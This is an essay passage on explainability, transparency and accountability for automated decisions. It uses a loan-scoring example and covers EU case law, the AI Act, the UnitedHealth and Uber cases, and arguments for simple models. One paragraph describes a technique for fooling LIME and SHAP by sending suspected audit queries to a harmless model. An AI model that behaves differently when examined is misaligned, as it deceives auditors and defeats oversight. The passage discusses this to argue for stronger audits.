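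Whether a bank would do this depends on its interests. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging her own model has reason to look for a good explanation, while a lender that expects a lawsuit has reason to look for one that won't hurt its case. The lender usually has several explanations to choose from, because it can pick the method, the settings and the comparison group. A bank that didn't want to discuss how it treats debts could compare the applicant with a borderline one, which gives her debts an attribution of 0, without stating anything false. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanation methods are unsuitable for meeting legal transparency duties in adversarial situations.

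A dishonest lender could go further and build a model that discriminates against real people but appears unbiased when examined with popular explanation methods, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME, for instance, tests a model on invented cases, which often look unlike real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell the two apart, and their system sent real cases to a biased model and invented cases to a harmless one, so the explanations mostly described the harmless model. An applicant who saw only the explanation could not detect this trick, but an auditor could by testing the system with realistic applications or inspecting the code.

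These objections don't rule out every post hoc explanation, but they do mean that someone needs to test explanations from an interested party. A person with enough access to run those tests could often query the model directly instead.

Legal critics of European AI policy worry more broadly that explanation will replace disclosure. Disclosure lets outsiders see data, documents or code and draw their own conclusions. When an organisation offers an explanation instead, it chooses what to mention about something it continues to hide. If regulators accept this as transparency, a company can satisfy them while keeping its model closed, and journalists and researchers lose the material they need to raise an alarm.

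A bank can send an applicant a letter explaining its decision and also give its code to an auditor. Supporters of explanation can fairly say that the code would not help the applicant, but critics argue that organisations will offer explanations in place of code. The framework by Beaudouin and colleagues makes this substitution easier because it counts an explanation as part of transparency.

### Which access verifies which claim

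The access auditors need depends on the claim. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the main options. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and observe the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and internal calculations, and can retrain the model to see how it changes. Grey-box access falls in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how people built and used the system, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

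For the loan, the options work out roughly as follows.

| The bank's claim | What a checker needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We would have approved you with lower debts and six more years in your job" | Black-box access | The bank provides a different version for the test |
| "More missed payments never raise a score" | White-box access, or a proof about the model | The model is too complicated to analyse |
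| "We don't penalise people for where they shop" | The full list of inputs, and white-box access | Another input stands in for the store |
| "We trained the model on borrowers like you" | Training data and documentation | The records are incomplete or badly labelled |
| "We refuse equal shares of reliable borrowers in both groups" | Decisions and later repayments | Nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid |
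| "We used these records and this version of the model for you" | Logs from the time of the decision | The bank never logged the version |

An auditor with only black-box access can disprove a general claim much more easily than confirm one. A single case in which an extra missed payment raises a score would refute the second claim. Confirming it by brute force would mean testing every possible applicant, and a form with ten questions and ten possible answers to each has ten billion combinations. An auditor who has the points table can confirm the claim by checking the sign in front of the 15.

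Casper and colleagues give further reasons for white-box access. Auditors can use a model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, which works much better than guessing. They can also retrain a model slightly to find harmful abilities it doesn't normally display. These reasons apply more to large general-purpose models than to a bank's credit-scoring model.

Developers object that wider access could let someone steal their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need their own copy of the weights. They could run white-box tests remotely through a controlled connection or work at the developer's site, with legal penalties for leaks. Financial auditors already see confidential records on similar terms. These safeguards seem to answer the objection fairly well, although somebody still has to decide which auditors to trust.

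### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The European Union's highest court dealt with several of these problems in a dispute over a mobile phone contract. Relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, an Austrian operator refused to give a customer, known in court papers as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog, CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

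The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gave CK a right of access. Under Article 15, this includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to SmarterArticles, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither provided this information nor adequately explained why it could not. That decision was final, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce it. CK, who still had no explanation, challenged them, and the Vienna court hearing her challenge referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

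The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles that it "actually applied", in a way that shows which personal data it used and how. Neither a copy of the algorithm nor a list of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that a company might say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

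The words "actually applied" matter because they seem to require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. The Vienna court had also been concerned with whether CK could check what the company told her. The summary at the head of *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025) lists verification of the information's accuracy among the subjects of the case.

The Court's solution for trade secrets makes such checks possible. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that national law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen discusses the consequences for Section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act,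 which contained such a ban. In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling.

This arrangement fits well with the argument that explanation depends on transparency. CK may never see the formula, but someone other than Dun & Bradstreet can compare it with the company's explanation. But the procedure begins only when a company claims secrecy. A company that sends a plausible but false explanation makes no such claim, and the recipient may have no reason to complain.

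### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. A person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, it will probably have limited practical impact beside the GDPR for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

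artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, so the postponement doesn't cover it.

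People have formally had this right since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A bank could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. No court appears to have settled the question.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act generally applies to high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that leaves its model unchanged might therefore avoid the duty for years, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

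### Duties without the evidence

Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer, which often doesn't have the necessary evidence. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describe AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, software and human choices, often under the control of different organisations. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log inputs and outputs, but tend not to log the model version, its instructions, the thresholds or the configuration. Suppliers also update models, so the version a company tested may no longer be available months later.

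Suppose the bank's supplier changed the deduction for each missed payment from 10 points to 15 a week before the applicant applied. With her corrected record, she would have scored 44 under the old table and received the loan, but she would have scored 39 under the new one. The bank therefore needs to know which version it used. It could work this out from the logged score, because her original file would have scored 34 under the old table and 24 under the new one. With a neural network, the bank probably couldn't identify the version from the score and inputs unless the supplier had kept a copy of each version.

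Public bodies have similar problems. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that ministries with outsourced algorithms knew little about them and referred questions about quality to the suppliers.

The AI Act is meant to close part of this gap. Providers of high-risk systems will have to build in automatic logging and give deployers enough information to interpret the outputs, and deployers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But these duties have been postponed. If Article 86 already applies, deployers have to explain decisions more than a year before the law requires anyone to create the records needed to do so.

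The Digital Omnibus also clarified how bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can get documentation about AI systems. These bodies ask the national market surveillance authority, which must request the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several countries had still not appointed the authorities they need to supervise certain AI systems.

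Until the postponed duties apply, a bank that wants evidence has to ask for it when it buys the model. Its contract could require the supplier to record every change, keep old versions working and let an auditor run them. If a bank's existing contract lacks these terms, the supplier may charge for them or refuse, and the bank would still have to give the applicant an explanation under the GDPR.

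## Whether accountability needs all three properties

A bank could spend a lot of money on publishing information, buying a model that people can follow and writing truthful letters to the applicants it refuses. The usual argument that accountability requires all of this has four premises:

1. A forum can hold an actor accountable only if it can judge the actor's conduct.
2. To judge the conduct, the forum needs information about the system and how the actor used it, so the system must be transparent.
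3. The forum has to understand this information, including how the model turns inputs into outputs, so the model must be interpretable.
4. The forum needs the reasons for the particular decision in dispute, so the decision must be explainable.

NIST, the US standards agency, supports the claim about information. It states that "Accountability presupposes transparency", and adds that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair. But NIST does not endorse the whole argument. It treats the desirable properties of AI systems as things to balance, and notes that they rarely all apply in the same setting.

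Two steps in the argument also need more support. A forum judges the bank's conduct, which it might understand without understanding the model. And "the reasons for the decision" could mean either the bank's reasons for refusing people like the applicant or the calculation that gave her a score of 24.

### Information without the code

Almost everyone agrees that a forum needs some information, but it may not need the source code. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that seeing the code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. They proposed that organisations use cryptography to prove they followed a fixed rule.

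Suppose 80 applicants qualify for a special loan, but the bank can fund only 50 and draws lots. Anyone reading the bank's code could see that the program picks names at random, but not whether the bank had rerun it until its favourites won. Under a scheme like the one Kroll and colleagues describe, the bank would publish a commitment to a secret number before applications closed. Afterwards it would combine the secret number with a public one that nobody could have predicted, and the result would determine the draw. The bank could then prove that the winners followed from those two numbers, without publishing anyone's application.

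Kroll and colleagues use "procedural regularity" to mean, in this case, that the bank applied the same rule to everyone and fixed the rule before it knew who would benefit. A forum that only wants to rule out favouritism may need nothing more. It would still need transparency, but in the form of evidence that the bank met these conditions rather than access to the code.

### Paying without understanding

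Strict liability is a good counterexample to the claim that a forum must understand the model. Suppose the law made banks pay for any loss caused by a wrong credit record, whether or not they were at fault. The applicant would have to show that one of the missed payments belonged to a stranger, that the bank would otherwise have approved her, and what the refusal cost her.

An expert could run the model once with the corrected record to find out whether the bank would have approved her. She would still fall one point short, so the wrong record did not cause the refusal and her claim would fail. She would have won under the supplier's older table, so the court needs the right version of the model and a way to run it. It does not need to understand how the model works, so the same test could be used on a neural network.

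*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates the question of who is to blame for a harm from who must compensate the victim. It argues that the two questions require different information and that answering one does not settle the other. In the loan case, for example, whoever mixed up the two files may deserve blame even though the mistake did not change the result. Strict liability can also require a bank to pay compensation when it is not to blame.

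A forum that wants to assign blame would mostly examine what people did and knew. It would ask who decided to match credit records by name alone, whether anyone had warned that this caused mix-ups, and who thought checking was too expensive. Understanding the model matters more if the accusation is that someone should have foreseen a failure. An engineer might reply that nobody could have predicted how a neural network would treat an unusual file. That may excuse the engineer, but it is a poor defence for the executive who chose to make loans with an unpredictable model.

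Defenders of the original argument could answer that paying compensation is not the same as being accountable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) draws this distinction, and also warns that when lines of accountability are blurred, people treat harms as bad luck and victims bear the loss. Strict liability can shift that loss to the bank without making anyone justify anything. Binns's definition of accountability requires justification, so a bank that pays but offers none has not been accountable in his sense. The counterexample is therefore decisive only for people who want accountability mainly as a way to secure compensation.

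### Reliability instead of reasons

The claim that a forum needs reasons for each decision has attracted the most criticism. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) discusses three philosophical defences of opaque systems and replies to them.

Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine often does without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London thinks that where nobody understands the underlying causes, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one would harm patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

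Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended computational reliabilism in 2021. On this view, a doctor can be justified in trusting an AI system's recommended dose of chemotherapy because the system is reliable, even if nobody can explain the dose. The system counts as reliable only if its developers specified, coded and maintained it properly, and its outputs are a sensible basis for the decision according to expert knowledge. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard even if it did well on its test.

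Maya Krishnan (2020) rejected several reasons for wanting interpretable models. She argued that reliability can justify a decision, and that people can detect discrimination from statistics on outcomes without looking inside the model. She also thought that people could combine their own judgement with a model's output if they knew which features the model considered.

Buijsman connects these arguments to what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a particular verdict is justified because it came from such a procedure.

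This comparison also supports the other side. In the example of 1,000 loan applications, the bank refuses 288 people, and 54 of them (about 19%) would have repaid. A refused applicant can accept that the bank's procedure is reliable and still want to know whether she is one of the 54. Criminal defendants can have a lawyer, challenge the evidence and appeal to a higher court. These safeguards help make trials reliable, and most of them work by examining the reasons for a particular verdict.

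### Accurate systems and the people who use them

In his main reply, Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate system improves outcomes only if that person knows when to follow or overrule it. Experiments suggest that people are bad at this.

In a 2023 study by Max Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They gave an initial answer, saw the answer of an AI system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. They earned extra money for correct answers. The control group was right 55.5% of the time without AI assistance and 53.9% with it. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, though they would have done much better by always copying the system.

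Telling people how accurate a model is has only a small effect on how often they agree with it. Ming Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that participants who were told a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, compared with 75% for those told it was 60% accurate. Feedback on the model's performance had a somewhat larger effect. Agreement settled at around 75% if the model had been right 55% of the time, and at 85–90% if it had been right every time.

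People can also trust a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one. They spent less time on the task and clicked less, apparently because they had stopped checking. More experienced recruiters did better than others with the less accurate system but worse with the more accurate one.

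Another experiment, from 2023, involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4 performed 40% better at developing new products, although their ideas were less varied. On a business problem where the model lacked some of the context, their answers were 23% worse than those of consultants who worked without it. A short training session on using the model increased the drop from 16% to 29%. GPT-4 is now very old, so these numbers are a poor guide to current models, but people may well check a better model even less.

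These studies are strong evidence that an accurate system does not necessarily lead to accurate decisions, but weaker evidence for requiring explanations. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study made better decisions when given a less accurate system, not when given explanations, and no one would take that result as a reason for banks to buy less accurate models.

Buijsman acknowledges that the direct evidence on explanations is mostly discouraging. In several experiments, participants who saw which features mattered most to a model, or who received counterfactual explanations, hardly improved in their reliance on the system or their overall performance. They were also no better at predicting what the system would do with new inputs. Buijsman infers that these explanations failed to make the systems understandable, so the experiments are little help in judging whether real understanding would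 improve the results. That is plausible, but by this reasoning almost no negative result could count against his view.

He does have some positive evidence. In two studies, explanations designed to make the AI's answers easier to check reduced overreliance and improved performance. In a 2024 study by Nicolas Spatola, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Participants who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and they kept relying on it when its answers got worse. In these cases, people seem to have benefited from an easy way to check an answer, which requires much less than following how a model works.

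Explanations may also help people correct mistakes after a decision. An applicant who disputes a missed payment only needs to see her record. But if she accepts the facts and thinks the bank weighed them badly, she needs to know how it weighed them. Developers also need to know why a system fails. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but most errors are harder to diagnose. Buijsman concedes that hoping for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can often do little except retrain the model.

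Other philosophers want explanations even if these do not improve outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to advocate for themselves, both when planning how to deal with a system of rules and when challenging a mistake. Seth Lazar considers them a condition of legitimate power in a democracy. Michele Loi and colleagues offer a less demanding alternative, in which organisations publish a system's goals, how they turned those goals into technical specifications and how well the system meets them. Buijsman thinks this would let people object to a system as a whole, but not challenge its reasoning in a single case.

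### Decisions that people can explain themselves

Current methods cannot properly explain the most complex models, so a strict requirement for explanations would rule these models out of high-stakes decisions. Buijsman proposes instead that people must be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. This means avoiding systems whose output is more or less the decision itself, and giving AI a different role.

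He gives three examples:

- A system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests instead of a diagnosis. Doctors can then explain the diagnosis by the test results.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined images independently, and a concern from either led to further tests. This found more cancers with less work than the usual two radiologists.
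- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims that receive a high score. An employee evaluates the rest without AI assistance, so a person can explain every refusal.

The bank could copy the insurer by having its model approve 712 of the 1,000 applicants and having loan officers who never see the scores decide the other 288. An officer could then give a refused applicant the actual reasons for the decision. This approach would largely remove the problem of explaining the model to her, and it is probably the best part of Buijsman's paper.

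However, the model's scores would still determine who has to wait for an officer. With the same numbers, 24% of group A and 48% of group B would be sent for review. If the review took two weeks, people in group B would face that delay twice as often, and no officer could explain why. Officers might also guess that every application they receive has scored badly, and they may make more mistakes than the model. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice, despite all the problems of relying on it, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with an explainable but less accurate process.

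### When nobody has to answer

Suppose the bank has all three properties. It publishes its points table, anyone can follow the table, and the letter to the applicant is true. She proves that one of the missed payments is not hers, but the bank refuses to correct the record. She knows what the bank did wrong but cannot make it fix the error.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, calls transparency without accountability "publication without consequence" and explainability without accountability "description without judgement". It observes that organisations routinely deploy language models without naming who is accountable, recording how an output came about or defining a route to correction and redress.

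A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth Group shows how hard it can be to establish who made a decision. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, which provide public Medicare benefits through a private insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after patients leave hospital, using a tool called nH Predict that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued the company, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), they also allege that the company counted on patients being too ill, uninformed or poor to appeal.

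UnitedHealth denies using the tool this way. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians deny coverage on medical grounds, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They use the tool to plan for patients' discharge and to help set the dates for reviewing whether care is still necessary. So even by the company's account, nH Predict has some influence on when a patient's coverage is reviewed, though not on the outcome of the review.

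The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The contract claims survived, so the remaining dispute is about whether UnitedHealth followed its policy documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims. None of the plaintiffs had completed the official appeals process, which the law normally requires before a lawsuit. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the judge waived this requirement because the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile.

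In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota later required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company also has to identify the people who developed the tool and the members of its internal AI review board, and to disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care. It does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code, which the court did not consider relevant to the contract claims.

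This supports the view that a forum can investigate conduct without fully understanding a model. The court wanted evidence about people, incentives and oversight to find out whether software had replaced doctors. It also cited a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the tool caused the increase.

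The plaintiffs needed more than two years of litigation to get this order, and the case is still far from a judgment. In August, the parties were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence to the claim for damages (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The plaintiffs want to recover, among other losses, the extra amount that members paid for a claims review they allegedly did not receive, which could be calculated without explaining any nH Predict output. The court still had to decide whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected members, and had given the plaintiffs until September to submit expert evidence on that question (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In the same month, Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New.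 Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) responded to viral posts that presented the case as breaking news, along with an alleged error rate of 90% that no court has ruled on.

### What the Uber fine turned on

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, traces the case to a complaint that a human rights group made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour. It also deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings.

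PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports two grounds for the fine. Uber's software cut off drivers' income before any person had assessed these cases, which broke the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions with significant effects. Uber also failed to inform drivers adequately about these decisions. The authority did not say how much of the fine was for each ground.

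Neither ground was that the software was too complex to understand. Uber could have used a fully interpretable rule, such as "deactivate every driver with a rating below 4.5", published it and quoted it in every notice. Applying that rule without human involvement would still have been a problem.

Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). The Dutch authority had not published its full decision when the compliance company Kaamel wrote *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), so outsiders could not yet compare the evidence on permanent deactivations.

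Adding a person to the process is not enough to make it lawful. European guidelines require meaningful human involvement, and someone who approves every score does not provide it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Kaamel adds that a decision is still automated even if it can be appealed afterwards. Dell'Acqua's experiment suggests that meaningful review will be hard to maintain, because even conscientious professionals may stop checking a system that is usually right. Some legislators are also relaxing the rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the UK has allowed most significant automated decisions if certain safeguards are in place.

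The drivers could not have achieved this result by reading a better explanation. A human rights group brought their complaint, the digital rights organisation PersonalData.io helped them seek their data, and two regulators worked on the case. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that transparency and counterfactual explanations promise to empower individuals but create new forms of dependence. That seems true of the drivers, though they were better off depending on a regulator that could impose a fine than on Uber's own account of its software.

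Even a very large fine serves only some of the purposes of accountability. It may deter other companies, but it does not repay the drivers' lost income. PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action for compensation.

### What each purpose needs

Accountability therefore does not always need all three properties, because different purposes need different properties. In the table, a property is "needed" only if a forum could not achieve the purpose without it. Many properties that are not needed in this sense would still save a forum a lot of time.

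| Purpose | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting one decision | Needed: the person's own records | Needed if she disputes the reasoning and not just the facts | Not needed if someone can run the model | A right to contest, and someone with the power to reverse the decision |
| Correcting the system | Needed: error rates and outcomes by group | Not needed for each decision | Needed only if testing cannot cover the important cases | Someone who can order changes |
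| Blaming | Needed: who decided what, and what they knew | Needed for people's choices, but not always for the model's output | Needed only if the accusation depends on what people could have foreseen about the model | A responsible person or organisation |
| Compensating | Needed: evidence of the loss and its cause | Needed only if causation depends on why the model gave an output | Not needed if tests or records can show the cause | A rule about who pays |
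| Deterring | Needed: enough for breaches to come to light | Not needed | Not needed | A sanction large enough to matter |
| Showing respect | Needed: that the organisation used a model | Needed: true reasons that the person can understand | Not needed if the reasons are available another way | Someone who listens and replies |

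## The case for simpler models

Forums can often manage without an interpretable model, but someone then has to test the system and check any explanations provided with it. A bank could avoid some of that work by using a simpler system.

A lender could simplify its scoring system in at least four ways. It could use fewer inputs, for instance by no longer asking how long applicants have been in their jobs. It could use a simpler form of model, such as a points table instead of a neural network. It could use fewer components, for instance by scoring applicants with one model instead of a chain of models that estimate income, look for fraud and predict repayment. Or it could give the model a narrower task, such as scoring only small personal loans.

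A model can be simple in one way and complex in another. A neural network with three inputs can still be hard to follow. COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, seems to have a fairly simple formula but a very long survey. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that the survey covers more than 130 factors. If staff get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of these surveys will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% for the three inputs in the bank's points table.

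### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first argument against explaining complex models is that a bank could replace its model with an explanation that matched it for every applicant, and any other explanation is wrong about some applicants. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell from the bank's letter whether it is wrong about them.

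Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs very well can get the reasons wrong. Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, included race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS itself never does. (This doesn't affect ProPublica's other finding, about the difference in error rates.)

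A simple model avoids both problems because it needs no separate explanation. Rudin argues that short rule lists and logistic regression often predict about as well as neural networks when the data is carefully prepared and structured, with meaningful inputs such as columns for income or missed payments. For this large class of problems, she calls the usual objection that complex models predict better a myth.

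She also thinks that interpretability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model's results can see what is wrong with the data. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements.

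Finally, people often have to combine a score with facts that the model ignores. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Some may not know this, but they could see it if they had the formula. Rudin concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and says she has not yet found one that needs a complete black box.

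The first step is probably the weakest, because it works against surrogates but not against counterfactuals, which don't imitate the model. Rudin replies that the bank doesn't know which change would be easiest for an applicant, who may not know either until she tries. That is a good objection to sending her a single counterfactual, and a points table would let her compare all her options. But the bank could also let her query a complex model as often as she liked. The case for simpler models therefore depends heavily on whether they are as accurate as complex ones. Babic and Cohen expect them to be less accurate in some cases, including in medicine.

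### Why a good simple model often exists

Many datasets do not single out one best model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use it to explain why simple models so often do well. They define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class F that are almost as good as the best one:

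R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

Here L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data (for example, its share of wrong decisions), f̂ is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is a small margin. If the bank's best model makes 100 errors per 1,000 applicants and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that makes at most 110 errors per 1,000.

The larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Suppose 1% of the complex models are in the set, and the simple models are scattered among the complex ones as if at random. The chance that none of 500 simple models is in the set is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If only one complex model in 100,000 is in the set, that chance is over 99%.

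Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not really a random sample, so they also give an argument that does not assume random sampling. It requires every good complex model to have a simple model close to it, meaning one that gives similar outputs. It also requires the loss to change gradually, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses. If a complex model is far enough inside the Rashomon set, the simple model close to it will also be in the set.

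To test the idea, they estimated the share of good models for 38 public datasets by sampling decision trees seven questions deep. Where this share was large, five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to big collections of trees, performed within about five percentage points of each other. However, "large" meant around one tree in 10³⁹, far too few for the random-sample argument to guarantee anything. The margin for counting a model as good was also five percentage points, which would let the bank's errors rise from 100 to 150. The algorithms sometimes performed alike even when the share was small, so the share is an incomplete guide.

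If a bank runs several ordinary algorithms on its data and they all perform about equally well, searching for a simple model is probably worth the effort. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) offers some support for this. On 19 datasets, good models made up a larger share of the simpler model classes than of the more complex ones.

Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* proves, within a formal framework, that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the improvement may be tiny, and a simple model that is only slightly less accurate is still in the Rashomon set.

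### How much accuracy simple models lose

The best-known comparison pits COMPAS against three rules that a computer program learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) tested rule lists of this kind against COMPAS and found almost no difference in accuracy. But both are wrong about one person in three, and Rudin herself says that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is good evidence that the public gains little from keeping COMPAS secret, but weak evidence about complex machine learning.

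In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model she had worked on won a prize.

Since Rudin helped develop several of these models, independent comparisons are valuable. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared three types of complex model with four interpretable ones on two public policy tasks. One task was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. Because schools can't tutor every student and assessors can't inspect every house,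 the researchers also measured each model's precision, the share of correct picks among the 25% of cases it ranked highest.

| Task and measure | Best complex model | Best simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending: accuracy | 66.0% (COMPAS) | 66.5% |
| Students: accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students: precision in the top 25% | 77% | 77% |
| Houses: accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses: precision in the top 25% | 85% | 78% |

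The last row matters most to the assessors. If they inspected a quarter of the houses, they would go to about 380 more wrong addresses with the simple model than with the complex one, although the two have nearly the same overall accuracy. A bank that lends only to its highest-scoring applicants should likewise compare models on those applicants.

A newer comparison also favours complex models, by a small margin. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares models by AUC. For loans, this would be the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who repays above a random one who defaults. The black box reached 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The researchers also turned explanations of the black box into predictors, and the one built from SHAP explanations reached 0.895. They conclude that an accurate black box with good explanations gives up very little,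 which counts somewhat against Rudin's view.

That argument is reasonable for a data scientist who wants to know how a model behaves in general. It is less convincing for a refused applicant, because explanations that predict well on average can still be wrong about her. Someone relying on the SHAP explanations would also know slightly less about who repays than someone using the additive model, which needs no approximation.

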